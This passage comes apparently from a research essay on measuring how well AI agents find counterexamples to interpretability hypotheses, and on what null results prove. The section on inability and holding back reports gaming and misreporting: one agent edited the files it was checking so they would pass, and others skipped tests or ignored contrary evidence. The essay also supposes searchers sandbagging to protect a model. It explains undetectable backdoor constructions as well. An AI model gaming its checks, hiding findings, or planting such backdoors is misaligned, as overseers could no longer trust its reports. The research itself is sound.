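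Excluding kisses and necklaces is simple, but the evidence doesn't show that they are the cause. Of the ten worst matched pairs that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso list, four involve a kiss, three a necklace, two a basketball and one a ring. Kisses and necklaces therefore appear in seven of the ten, well above the 2.5 expected by chance, since the dataset has eight equally likely objects. But "Rachel" is the repeated name in four of the ten, including both basketball pairs, and the dataset has dozens of names. The circuit may perform poorly on "Rachel" as well as on kisses, or instead of them.

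The researcher can test these explanations against each other with four versions of one listed prompt, in which Brandon and Rachel are at a garden and Rachel gives someone a kiss. One version is the original, one changes "kiss" to "bone", one changes "Rachel" to "Erin", and one changes both. If the divergence falls only when the object changes, that supports the romantic explanation. The researcher should repeat the test with other names and places, because this prompt may be unusual in some other way.

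If the explanation holds up, the researcher can look for the missing parts by repeatedly halving the set of heads outside the circuit. Suppose this leads to one head, and the researcher claims that this head helps the model choose the recipient of a romantic gift. If the claim is right, the original circuit should also fail on "bouquet" and "love letter", which weren't in the dataset, and restoring the head should fix those failures. Copying the head's activations from a prompt about a bone into a prompt about a kiss should bring the failure back. If these predictions hold, the revision is progressive in Lakatos's sense.

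A researcher who excludes kisses and necklaces can't make such predictions, but the narrower claim may be good enough for their purpose. They should list the excluded objects by name, because it's unclear whether "romantic" covers a ring. They should also report the exclusion as a known failure, because a reader who sees only the final scope could easily assume the researcher started with it.

### Why a revision needs a fresh search

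A revised hypothesis needs a new search because the researcher designed it to fit the counterexamples already found. The three-digit toy model flips its answer only when all three digits are equal. Suppose a searcher reports (5, 5, 5) and (2, 2, 2), and the researcher concludes that the model flips whenever the first two digits are equal. This new rule fits both counterexamples and every input whose first two digits differ, but it is wrong on the 10 × 9 = 90 inputs whose first two digits match and whose third is different. The original hypothesis was wrong on only 10 inputs. A single test on (5, 5, 6) would refute the new rule.

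The old counterexamples are still worth keeping, because rerunning them after each revision takes little effort and shows whether a change has brought back an earlier failure. The new search should use inputs that played no part in the revision, and preferably a searcher that hasn't seen the earlier attempts, since one that has may keep trying variations of the known failure.

Even a revision that only narrows the scope needs a new search. The earlier searcher may have stopped at its first success, or spent most of its budget on variations of the kiss example, and so barely tested the six remaining objects. The researcher should also record the number of revisions and what each one changed. If the hypothesis has been revised to exclude two objects, then a name, then a sentence pattern, without predicting anything new, it is only being narrowed to avoid counterexamples, as happened with the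 polyhedra.

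## Measuring how well an AI agent finds counterexamples

When an AI agent finds nothing wrong with a revised hypothesis, the researcher needs to know how likely the agent was to find an error if there was one. The researcher can estimate this by testing the agent on planted errors.

### Planted errors mixed with true hypotheses

The researcher starts with hypotheses that they know to be true of some model, and makes some of them false by changing a detail, such as what a head looks for. The test then goes like this:

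1. For each planted error, the researcher finds at least one counterexample and keeps it on file, so that they know there is something to find.
2. They mix the planted errors with unchanged true hypotheses and remove anything that would tell them apart.
3. The searcher gets each hypothesis in a separate run, with the same tools, time and instructions as in a real search.
4. The researcher checks every reported counterexample in the usual way.

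The hit rate, which estimates detection power, is the share of planted errors for which the searcher produced a valid counterexample. The false alarm rate is the share of true hypotheses for which it reported an invalid one. The results for 20 hypotheses of each kind might be:

| Hypotheses | Valid counterexample | Invalid counterexample | Nothing found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 planted errors | 18 | 0 | 2 |
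| 20 true hypotheses | 0 | 3 | 17 |

The estimated detection power is 18/20, or 90%, but with only 20 planted errors the exact 95% interval is wide, from about 68% to 99%. Even if the searcher had found all 20, the interval would extend down to 83%, so the searcher could still miss about one error in six. If it had found 180 of 200, the interval would narrow to about 85% to 94%. The estimated false alarm rate is 3/20, or 15%, with an interval of 3% to 38%.

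Including true hypotheses in the test is useful even though the researcher's checks will throw out invalid counterexamples. If all the hypotheses in the test are known to be false, the searcher has a reason to keep looking after it would normally have given up. True hypotheses also show how much checking the searcher will create for the researcher. When the check depends on judgement, such as deciding whether a text contains reasoning, they show whether the procedure ever lets a true hypothesis pass.

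A searcher's detection power depends on its budget. *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025) gives a language model a faulty program and lets it submit one input to try to make the program fail. A searcher with a 10% chance of success on one attempt would have a 65% chance over ten independent attempts. Results also vary by chance, so *CodeHacker* (2026), which has agents attack wrong answers to programming problems, defines the success rate as an average over the randomness in the agent. Estimating that average for a hypothesis means running the searcher several times on each planted error. Five runs on each of 20 errors don't count as 100 independent tests, because a searcher that misses an error once will probably miss it again.

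### Why planted errors may be too easy

The hit rate depends on which errors the researcher plants. A searcher that tries 59 random inputs to the toy model has a 95% chance of finding an error that affects 5% of inputs, but only a 45% chance of finding the flip. If 15 of 20 planted errors each affected 5% of inputs and the other 5 were as rare as the flip, the searcher would find 16 or 17 on average. The researcher would then estimate a detection power of about 82%, which is far too high if the real hypothesis has a flaw like the flip.

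Natural errors are probably harder to find than planted ones. A researcher can plant only errors they can think of, and natural errors are ones they overlooked. The researcher's own tests will also have caught most of the common natural errors before the search begins. To correct for this earlier testing, the researcher can run the same tests on the planted errors and discard any that they catch.

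Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Falsify?*, did this with natural errors. Their benchmark, REFUTE, consists of wrong programs that people submitted to the programming competition site Codeforces. To remove programs that were easy to break, they had a language model write a generator of test inputs from the problem statement alone, ran it for up to a minute, and dropped the 58 of 403 programs it broke. They gave priority to programs that had passed all the organisers' tests before another contestant broke them.

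They also removed 21 programs containing code that gave a wrong answer only if one unlikely number appeared in the input. This code was apparently a deliberate trap, perhaps meant to earn points for the people who "broke" the programs. Random inputs would almost never trigger such an error, but anyone who read the code would see it. An error planted in a hypothesis can also be too easy to spot if the altered detail reads strangely beside the rest. The searcher would then be detecting the edit, and the hit rate wouldn't carry over to errors that nobody inserted.

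One way to check for this is to show someone planted and natural errors side by side, without labels, and ask which are which. *WitnessGym* (Qi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) did this for a benchmark of planted software bugs, and the two language models it tested found it hard to tell the planted bugs from historical ones. This suggests that the planted bugs look realistic, but they might still be easier to trigger. *WitnessGym* kept a planted bug only if one of the project's existing tests exposed it, which guarantees that every bug has a counterexample but excludes bugs those tests would miss.

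Researchers could also use old mechanistic hypotheses that later work refuted, such as the simple account of induction heads. These errors arose naturally, but the agent may have read about the refutation during training. Sinha and colleagues had less of this problem because Codeforces doesn't publish the full inputs that broke a program, except for trivially small ones.

### Models with known mechanisms

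Researchers need a true hypothesis before they can plant errors in it, and nobody has a detailed hypothesis about a naturally trained language model that they can be sure of. They therefore build models whose mechanism they know. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* describes three resources. Tracr is the compiler that produced the synthetic circuits in Shi and colleagues' tests, but the weights it produces are unrealistic. InterpBench retrains Tracr models so that their weights and activations look more like those of a naturally trained model. The training rewards following the compiled circuit and penalises contributions from outside it. FIND tests how well a system can describe black-box functions. A searcher can vary the inputs to such a function but has no circuit to intervene on.

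One InterpBench model reads a sequence of letters and outputs, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". Given "c x a", it outputs 0, 1/2, 1/3. An MLP in the first layer marks each "x", and a head in the next layer averages the marks. The researcher could plant errors of very different difficulty here:

| Planted error | How the searcher can refute it |
|---|---|
| The head divides the number of "x"s by the length of the whole sequence | "c x a" is enough, since the hypothesis predicts 0, 1/3, 1/3 |
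| The MLP doesn't mark an "x" that directly follows another "x" | "x x", where the hypothesis predicts 1, 1/2 and the model outputs 1, 1 |
| The head gets its marks from another part of the first layer | Only an intervention, since every output is as predicted |

A separate hit rate for each kind of error is more useful than a single overall rate, because it shows whether the agent is weak at interventions.

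InterpBench trains its models to suppress contributions from outside the circuit, which removes much of what makes real models hard to explain. In a real model, heads outside the circuit often contribute a little, and backup heads can take over when a researcher switches off the main ones. Hypotheses about real models tend to fail in these places, so InterpBench gives the searcher little chance to practise finding such failures. The 84 circuits that the paper takes from InterpBench are also small, averaging under two components each (163 in total), and they do tasks such as counting and sorting.

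An alternative is to plant the error in a natural model instead of in the hypothesis, as Liu and Chen did with their hidden pathways. The model keeps its natural complexity, and the researcher knows one mechanism that the original hypothesis leaves out. This method can measure hits but not false alarms, because a counterexample unrelated to the planted mechanism may still be valid.

### Agents that break wrong programs

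The largest body of evidence on how well AI agents find counterexamples concerns ordinary programs. The hypothesis is that a program solves a problem correctly for every allowed input, and another program can check each counterexample by comparing outputs.

REFUTE contains 324 wrong programs from contests in 2024 and early 2025. The language model receives the problem and one wrong program, and writes code that generates an input. It succeeds if the input obeys the problem's rules and the wrong program's output differs from a correct program's output. In the agent version, the model can run code up to ten times before submitting and can resubmit up to five times if its answer fails the validity checks.

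| Model | Problems it should be able to solve | Wrong programs broken, no code execution | Wrong programs broken, best agent version |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high) | 48.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.0% | 5.8% | 8.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10.8% | 2.4% | 3.7% |

Sinha and colleagues concluded that finding the flaw in someone else's program can be harder for a model than solving the problem. The comparison isn't quite like for like, because they estimated the solving rates instead of measuring them. A model rated r solves a problem rated p with probability

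1 / (1 + 10^((p − r)/400))

so o3-mini, rated 2130, has an even chance on a problem rated 2130 and a 9% chance on one rated 2530. The filtering also lowered the breaking rate. If the 58 easily broken programs had stayed in and the agent had broken all of them, its score would have been

(28 + 58) / (324 + 58) = 22.5%

Surprisingly, whether the models could break a program did not clearly depend on the difficulty of the problem, the skill of the program's author or the number of tests the program had passed. A researcher who grades planted errors by how hard they look to a person may therefore misjudge how hard they are for an AI to find.

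When Sinha and colleagues told the models to search with random inputs, the models had to write a slow but correct solution to compare outputs against. On average, 35% of these attempts ended in a false counterexample, and in 86% of those the model's solution was wrong. A searcher that tests mechanistic hypotheses mostly avoids this problem because it can run the model under study to get the true output. Even with the correct solution available for comparison, DeepSeek-V3's success rate in the study was only 15.1%, up from 4.0%.

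These scores are for models from early 2025, and current agents are much stronger. WitnessGym, published in September 2026, is a better guide to current agents. Qi and colleagues planted ten types of bug in six real Java projects to produce 1,300 cases. The agent receives the project and the bug's type and location, and has up to three attempts to write a test that exposes the bug. The best of six combinations of agent and model, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4, succeeded in 68.9% of cases. The worst scored about 50 percentage points lower, so an estimate of one agent's detection power can't be used for another. Success rates fell as Qi and colleagues rewrote more of the code around the bug and as the chain of function calls grew longer.

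REFUTE and WitnessGym set different tasks, so the jump from 9% to 69% doesn't measure progress. WitnessGym's agents know what kind of bug they are looking for and where it is. The equivalent for a mechanistic hypothesis would be telling the searcher that the description of a particular head is wrong. Agents in both benchmarks also know that an error exists, but a searcher testing a researcher's real hypothesis doesn't, so these scores probably overstate how often it would find an error.

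### Agents that study neural networks

Studies of interpretability agents show where a searcher is likely to fail, though they don't measure detection power directly. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* tested an agent called HyVE, run with four different language models, on the 84 InterpBench circuits. HyVE observes each component, proposes a role for it, and designs an intervention to test the proposal. If the test refutes the proposal, HyVE tries again, up to three times. For 17 of the 163 components, human judges rated how well the planned interventions tested the hypothesis.

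| Language model | Type of component correct | Description score (0 to 1) | Task identified | Code that ran without error | Quality of planned tests (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% | 1.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% | 1.24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% | 1.41 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% | 0.71 |

GPT-5.4 planned the best tests, but nearly half of its code crashed. Almost all of Claude Sonnet 4.6's code ran, but the tests it planned were weaker. Crashes matter more for an agent that searches for counterexamples than for one that explains a model, because a crashed test produces no counterexample and can be mistaken for a null result. The searching agent's report should therefore list finished and unfinished tests separately.

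HyVE's rankings changed completely on a natural model. The researchers gave it a ten-component circuit that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers, and three people rated the descriptions. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the best description score on the built models, got one component right and seven wrong, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 got eight right and none wrong. Gemini often assumed that parts whose activity correlated with the answer caused it. Ten components are too few for a firm ranking, but the reversal is a reason to doubt that hit rates on InterpBench carry over to language models.

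In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) tested newer agents on a natural model, Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT. The agent gets a concept, such as "Portuguese" or "cat", and searches the 131,072 features of a sparse autoencoder for the one that best represents it. It writes its own texts, including some meant to expose a wrong candidate, and measures how strongly features activate on them. Tan and colleagues then compared the agent's choice with a feature that experts had picked. They scored how prominent the chosen feature is among all the others when the concept appears (relative to the experts' choice), how well it separates texts about the concept from similar texts, and how much the model's output shifts towards the concept when the feature is amplified.

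| Agent | Overall | Prominence | Separation | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' feature | 85.6 | 100.0 | 98.9 | 57.8 |
| Kimi K3 (highest overall) | 65.8 | 74.3 | 92.9 | 30.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.4 | 75.4 | 91.9 | 29.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (lowest overall) | 50.3 | 46.9 | 83.4 | 20.5 |

The scores are averages over 20 concepts and three runs. They measure how well an agent chooses a feature, not how well it refutes a label, but the search records do include attempts to refute labels. In the task about cats, Claude Opus 5 had a candidate feature that activated at 32.9 on sentences about cats. It tried "Copycat killer" and got 44.0, then "Catalytic converter" and got 24.5. It concluded that the feature detects the letters "cat", dropped it, and ended up choosing the feature the experts had chosen.

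In other cases, agents wrote a good counterexample but ignored it. In one Portuguese task, Claude Opus 5 wrote matching sentences in Portuguese, Spanish and English. Its candidate feature activated at 3.8 on the Portuguese sentence and 4.5 on the English one, which contradicts the label, but the agent submitted the feature anyway. For "clinical symptoms", GLM-5.2 found that its candidate activated at 70.3 on a patient history that mentions no symptoms, but treated this as negligible in its report.

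A searcher's detection power is the probability that it runs a test that exposes the error, multiplied by the probability that it then recognises the result. If these are 90% and 80%, the detection power is 72%. Misreading results is the easier failure to fix. If the researcher sets the tolerance in advance, an ordinary program can compare every measurement with the hypothesis's prediction and flag the failures, so the agent only has to write the tests.

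### Using people as the yardstick

Researchers often lack planted errors, so they compare an agent with human experts instead. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.1 was asked to explain what each component does in six circuits that people had already published. GPT-5 judged whether its explanations matched the published ones. The agent did fairly well, but no better than Claude did when given a fixed set of experimental results in a single prompt.

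The human answers weren't always right. The published description of one head in the language model Pythia-160M says that it attends to the previous token. In 150 samples of ordinary text, the previous token got the head's highest attention only 42% of the time. If a researcher used that description as a "true" hypothesis, a good searcher would refute it, and the researcher would wrongly count this as a false alarm. Before counting any false alarm, researchers should check whether the supposedly true hypothesis has a valid counterexample.

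The other problem was that Claude already knew the published answer. When the researchers asked it about the IOI circuit without letting it run any experiments, it listed the heads and their roles from the paper, though it hadn't mentioned recognising the task during the analysis. An agent searching for counterexamples could similarly accept or reject a hypothesis because of what it has read. To test whether the agent used its experiments at all, the researchers mixed its results with shuffled ones. Accuracy hardly changed until the shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mixture, then fell sharply, so the agent was using the evidence, though memory may have helped at lower levels of noise. The same check works for counterexample search. If an agent's hit rate stays the same when its measurements are scrambled, it isn't getting its answers from them.

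The closest measure of how often an agent detects natural errors comes from MechEvalAgent, which looks for faults in interpretability research. *The Story is Not the Science* tested it on 30 research projects, 20 by AI agents and 10 by people, with one human expert reviewing each. MechEvalAgent found 67 (77%) of the 87 problems the experts found, and reported 51 more that they had missed. When it could not run code, its agreement with the experts dropped from over 80% to about 45%, and it flagged too many things as faulty.

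Overlap of this kind can give a rough estimate of how many problems both sides missed. Ecologists use the same method to count animals that they have caught and marked. If the two sides find problems independently, the experts' hit rate on MechEvalAgent's 118 problems (67/118, or 57%) should also be their hit rate on all problems. The estimated total is then

87 × 118 / 67 ≈ 153

The two sides found 138 problems between them, so about 15 would remain undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, because some problems are easy for everyone to find and others are hard for everyone, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate. The calculation also assumes that all 51 extra problems are real. The human reviewers gave MechEvalAgent's assessments an average of more than 4.7 out of 5, but those reviewers were among the paper's authors.

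### Inability, holding back and shared blind spots

An agent can miss an error because it isn't capable of finding it or because it doesn't try. Some agents clearly take shortcuts. The HyVE paper also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, on 31 circuits without HyVE's fixed steps. Claude Code ran an intervention on only 15 of them. It only looked at activations on 12, and on the other 4 it guessed the answer from the examples without loading the model. In early runs, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited the files it was checking so that they would pass, although its instructions forbade this.

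These agents may have had no aim beyond finishing the task. A more capable searcher could hold back on purpose, for instance because its training rewarded agreeing with people, or because a refutation would lead to changes in a model it is trying to protect. The researcher can test for a lack of effort by giving the searcher more time, clearer instructions or a reward for each valid counterexample. If the hit rate rises, effort was part of the problem. If it stays the same, the searcher may be unable to find more counterexamples, or it may still be holding back.

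Planted errors measure how well the searcher performs, whatever the reason, so they reveal a searcher that holds back on everything. They fail if the searcher can recognise a test and works harder on it. Researchers can make tests harder to recognise by mixing planted errors into normal work, in the same format as real hypotheses, but they can't be certain that a capable agent sees no difference. Planted errors also reveal little about a searcher that hides only one kind of finding, unless some of the planted errors are of that kind.

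A searcher can also miss counterexamples unintentionally. If it comes from the same developer as the model under study, it may have similar training data and habits, so it may not try the inputs on which that model behaves oddly. Using a searcher from a different developer reduces this risk, along with any motive to protect a related model, but different developers train on much of the same text. GPT-5, the judge in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, also showed signs of remembering the published IOI circuit.

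| Why the searcher misses errors | Do planted errors reveal it? | Does a searcher from another developer help? |
|---|---|---|
| It lacks the skill | Yes, if they are as hard as natural errors | Yes, if the other one is better |
| It puts little effort into everything | Yes | Yes, if the other one tries harder |
| It tries harder when it recognises a test | No | Sometimes |
| It hides one kind of counterexample | Only if they include that kind | Yes, unless the other one hides it too |
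| It shares a blind spot with the model under study | Only if they fall inside the blind spot | Partly, since some blind spots are common to both |

The value of a second searcher depends on how much their misses overlap. Suppose each misses 20% of errors. If the misses are independent, both miss the same error 4% of the time. Now suppose instead that 15% of errors are invisible to both. To miss 20% overall, each must miss about 6% of the remaining errors, and the chance that both miss an error is

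15% + 85% × 6% × 6% ≈ 15.3%

so the second searcher barely helps. The researcher can estimate the overlap by running both on the same planted errors and counting the ones that neither finds. With 20 errors and two good searchers, this number will usually be too small to tell 4% from 15%. The people who plant the errors may also share the blind spot, in which case no planted error will fall inside it.

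Natural misses, hypotheses that a searcher passed but someone later refuted, are a check on these measurements. Researchers can add them to the test set and run new searchers on them before the refutations appear in any searcher's training data. Such cases accumulate slowly, but they include errors nobody would have thought to plant.

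## What it shows when no counterexample is found

Suppose an agent that found 18 of 20 planted errors searches for a day for counterexamples to a researcher's real hypothesis and finds none. The researcher wants to know how much more confident to be in the hypothesis. Philosophers of science have given three main answers, and they disagree about whether passing a test makes a theory more probable.

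### Popper: surviving attempts at refutation

Karl Popper argued in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934, in English 1959) that scientists can never show a universal law to be true, because they can't observe every case it covers, but that one contrary case can refute it. He called a theory corroborated if it had survived serious attempts to refute it. Corroboration, he said, describes how well the theory has done so far, not how probable it is, and depends more on how severe the tests were than on how many there were. He also held that a law covering infinitely many cases has a probability of zero, however many tests it passes.

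This last argument doesn't apply to language models. GPT-2 reads at most 1,024 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257, so the number of possible inputs is finite, although that number has more than 4,800 digits. A claim about all of them can therefore have a probability above zero.

Popper also argued that a theory that claims more is less probable, because it can be wrong in more ways, but that scientists still prefer it to a vague one. "The toy model always answers True, with at most 20% errors" is a safe hypothesis because it claims so little. If researchers only wanted hypotheses that were likely to be true, they would write ones like this. Finding no counterexample is therefore more impressive when the hypothesis could have failed in many ways.

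Popper's account gives people little help in deciding what to do. The philosopher Wesley Salmon objected that if corroboration only describes past performance, it gives no reason to rely on a corroborated theory instead of an untested one. An engineer who wants to remove a behaviour by editing a circuit needs to know whether the hypothesis about that circuit will hold on inputs nobody has run.

### Mayo: whether the test would have found the flaw

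Deborah Mayo argues in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018) that passing a test is evidence for a claim to the extent that the test was severe, meaning it would probably have exposed the claim's flaws if it had any. An agent whose experiments all crash finds no counterexample to any hypothesis, true or false, so its null results are not evidence for any of them.

The severity of a search is close to its detection power, but severity depends on exactly what the researcher concludes. Suppose a researcher tries 59 random inputs on a model with 1,000 possible inputs, like the toy model, and it behaves as the hypothesis predicts on all of them.

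| Conclusion | Chance of seeing a failure if the conclusion were false |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 5% of inputs are exceptions | At least 95% |
| Fewer than 1% of inputs are exceptions | At least 45% |
| No input is an exception | As low as 6% |

The same 59 results are good evidence for the conclusion in the top row but almost no evidence for the one in the bottom row. When a null result gives little support for a claim, a researcher can often use it to support a weaker one.

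Critics have attacked Mayo's account because it doesn't assign probabilities to hypotheses. Suppose a lab has AI agents write 1,000 hypotheses, of which 10 are true, and gives each one to a searcher with a detection power of 90%. The 10 true hypotheses survive, and so do about 99 of the 990 false ones. Each survivor has passed a test that catches 90% of false hypotheses, but only about 9% of the survivors are true. The philosopher Colin Howson made a base-rate objection of this kind. Mayo replied that the share of true hypotheses in a collection doesn't measure how well anyone has tested a particular one.

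Her reply answers the question of what the search has shown, but someone deciding whether to rely on one of the surviving hypotheses needs the 9% figure.

### The Bayesian calculation

The Bayesian answer starts with the probability p that the researcher gave the hypothesis before the search. Call the searcher's detection power d. If the hypothesis is true, it has no valid counterexamples, so a null result is certain. If it is false, the searcher misses the error with probability 1 − d. Bayes' theorem then gives

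P(true | null result) = p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − d))

The formula is simpler in terms of odds, which are the probability that the hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after = odds before × 1/(1 − d)

For a hypothesis that starts at 30%, the odds are 3 to 7, or about 0.43.

| Detection power | Odds multiply by | Probability after a null result |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 32% |
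| 68% | 3.1 | 57% |
| 90% | 10 | 81% |

The 90% estimate comes from the searcher finding 18 of 20 planted errors, and 68% is the lower end of the interval around it. At the upper end, 99%, the probability of the hypothesis would rise to 98%. With only 20 planted errors, the researcher can't tell whether the null result has made the hypothesis slightly more likely than not or nearly certain.

The starting probability matters as much as the detection power. With a detection power of 90%, finding no counterexample raises the probability of a hypothesis from 5% to 34%, or from 60% to 94%. Researchers have no agreed way to choose the starting probability for a mechanistic hypothesis, and someone who shares Shlegeris's doubts about detailed explanations would start low. It is better to report that the result multiplies the odds by 10 and let readers apply this to their own starting odds.

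This calculation also shows why Popper was right to value claims that could easily fail. Suppose a researcher thinks a vague hypothesis is 80% likely to be true, but the searcher would have only a 10% chance of refuting it if it were false. A null result raises the researcher's confidence to 82%. If a precise hypothesis starts at 30% and the searcher would have a 90% chance of refuting it if it were false, a null result raises it to 81%. The researcher is now about equally sure of both, but learns much more about the model from the precise one.

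The formula assumes that a true hypothesis always survives. If the checks wrongly accept counterexamples to a share f of true hypotheses, the factor becomes (1 − f)/(1 − d). If a procedure rejects true and false hypotheses equally often, the factor is 1, and survival is no evidence for the hypothesis. This is why the lack of a positive control in Ma and colleagues' study of reasoning features matters even for a feature that passes.

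It also treats "false" as one possibility, although a hypothesis can be false in many ways. Suppose the researcher gives a 30% probability to the hypothesis being true, 35% to a flaw that affects 5% of inputs, and 35% to a flaw that affects 1%. After 59 random inputs without a failure, these probabilities become 59%, 3% and 38%. The rare flaw is now slightly more likely than before the search, because the sample has almost ruled out the common flaw but is only weak evidence against the rare one.

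### Searching again

The earlier example, in which each searcher misses 20% of errors, shows how much repeated searches help. The table compares the case where searchers miss errors independently with the case where 15% of errors are invisible to every searcher, again starting from 30%.

| Searches that found nothing | Independent misses | Shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 68% |
| 2 | 91% | 74% |
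| 3 | 98% | 74% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 74% |

If the agents share a blind spot with probability b, their failure to find a counterexample can never multiply the odds that the hypothesis is true by more than 1/b, which is about 6.7 here. Ten agents' failures can therefore be little more evidence than one agent's, especially if all ten are copies of the same model. A rival explanation that predicts the same result as the hypothesis on every test in the search limits the evidence in the same way, since repeating the tests can't distinguish the two.

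The researcher would do better to spend the extra effort on a different kind of searcher, such as a random sampler, a person, or an agent instructed to defend a rival explanation.

### What random sampling guarantees

Random sampling gives a guarantee without planted errors or a starting probability. It comes from the earlier formula (1 − q)ⁿ for the chance that n draws miss every failure. Setting this to 5% and solving for the failure rate q gives

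q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If 1,000 draws contain no failure, the researcher can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. If the rate were higher, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5%. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes about 3 million draws without a failure.

Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso derived a similar guarantee for the size of the deviation between a circuit and its model. The researcher draws n independent pairs of inputs, sorts the divergences from smallest to largest, and takes the one at rank k = (p + ε)n, rounded up. Here p is the percentile to be bounded and ε is a small safety margin. The probability that this value is at least as large as the true percentile is

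F(k − 1; n, p)

where F is the probability of at most k − 1 successes in n tries that each succeed with probability p. The reasoning is that the chosen value is too low only if at least k draws landed below the true percentile, and each draw does so with probability p.

| Percentile to bound | Safety margin | Confidence | Draws needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95th | 4 points | 95% | 59 |
| 95th | 1 point | 95% | 1,282 |
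| 99th | 0.5 points | 95% | 1,049 |
| 99.9th | 0.05 points | 99.9% | 31,236 |

In the top row, k is 59, so the bound is the largest of the 59 divergences. This is the same calculation as for the 59 inputs to the toy model.

The million pairs in their main experiment aren't independent, so they suggest counting them as only 1,000 samples. The 99.5th percentile of the sample is then an upper bound on the true 99th percentile with about 93% confidence. The formula gives no upper bound on the maximum, so the worst pair in the full scope could be much worse than any in the sample.

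Both guarantees need independent draws from a fixed distribution, but an adaptive searcher chooses each input based on the result of the last one. If an agent spends 1,000 attempts on variations of a sentence about a kiss, it has tested one idea very thoroughly, and the 0.3% figure doesn't apply. The agent may still have done a better job than 1,000 random draws would have, but only measuring its detection power can show this.

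The guarantees also apply only to the distribution that was sampled. If no input is more than r times as likely in actual use as it was in the sample, the failure rate in use can be up to r times as high. A limit of 0.3% then becomes 3% if r is 10 and 30% if r is 100. If people use inputs that the sample could never have contained, there is no limit. And someone who wants the model to fail will pick the failing inputs, however rare they are.

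### Claims that a model has no such mechanism

Some of the most important hypotheses for safety are claims that something is absent. For example, a researcher might claim that a coding model has no hidden rule that makes it write insecure code when a particular phrase appears in the prompt. Such a rule is a backdoor if somebody put it there on purpose.

Random sampling is impractical here. If the phrase consists of five particular GPT-2 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²³ possibilities, and a program that tried a million random phrases per second would need about ten billion years on average to find it. An agent can do better by guessing meaningful phrases or looking for traces of the rule inside the model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) showed that neither approach works for some backdoors.

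One of their constructions uses digital signatures. The owner of a secret key can sign any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Nobody without the secret key can feasibly produce a valid signature, even after seeing many others. In their example, a bank hires a dishonest company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company adds a small network that treats part of each application as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the added network overrides the model's answer. The company can then sell customers tiny changes to their applications that guarantee approval, for instance to the last digits of the loan amount.

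One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. By the theorem, if they exist, a dishonest trainer can alter any model so that no efficient algorithm without the trainer's secret key can find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. This holds even if the algorithm can read all the weights, so even a very good searcher has practically no chance of detecting the change by testing inputs.

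A searcher that can intervene on the model's activations has a better chance. Goldwasser and colleagues didn't try to hide the signature checker from someone who reads the weights, so the searcher might find it, force its output to "valid", and see the model's answer change. But no text the searcher can write would produce that activation, so the changed answer counts as a counterexample only if the hypothesis's scope includes states that the searcher can't reach from inputs.

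Their other main construction hides the backdoor from people who read the weights too. It applies to networks with one hidden layer of the form

answer = sign( Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) )

An honest trainer draws the weights gᵢ at random and trains only the wᵢ. A dishonest trainer does the same on the same data, except that the gᵢ come from a distribution that looks random but secretly depends on a key. Adding the key to any input x shifts the value inside every cosine by about half a turn. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, every term changes sign, and so does the answer.

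If certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient algorithm can distinguish this network from an honest one, even given all of the network's weights and training data. Modern cryptography relies on the same assumption, but nobody has proved it.

The hidden-weight construction covers only networks with one hidden layer and random weights that never change, so it doesn't show that backdoors are undetectable in general. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether such a backdoor could survive further training. The construction also needs a dishonest trainer, so the theorem doesn't suggest that ordinary training produces mechanisms of this kind. The key is the same for every input, so anyone who has a normal input and its triggered version can subtract one from the other to find the key and use the backdoor.

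For backdoors that meet the conditions, d is practically zero, so the Bayes factor is 1. A researcher who thinks there is a 2% chance that a model contains one should still think the chance is at least 2% after any number of failed searches. Evidence about how the model was made is more useful. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss having the trainer prove that they followed the agreed procedure, using random numbers the client supplies, although producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training.

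A more recent paper, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026), limits what attackers can hide when they can influence a model only through the labels of its training examples. If a training procedure installs a trigger rule from labelled examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard for any efficient procedure to learn, the attacker can't install it this way.

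Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attack and the reconstruction both succeeded when the secret was a single position in the input, and both stayed at chance when the secret was cryptographically hard to learn. But the defender in this argument already has labelled examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, which are what a searcher for counterexamples is trying to find. Kaneko says the result concerns reconstructing the rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists or finding a trigger.

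### Search compared with proof

A proof covers every input in its scope, so it could settle a claim that something is absent. But the theorem also applies to proofs. An efficient verifier that could certify that an honest network has no hidden trigger would have to reject the backdoored copy, and so could distinguish the two. The lattice assumption rules this out for networks like those in the hidden-weight construction.

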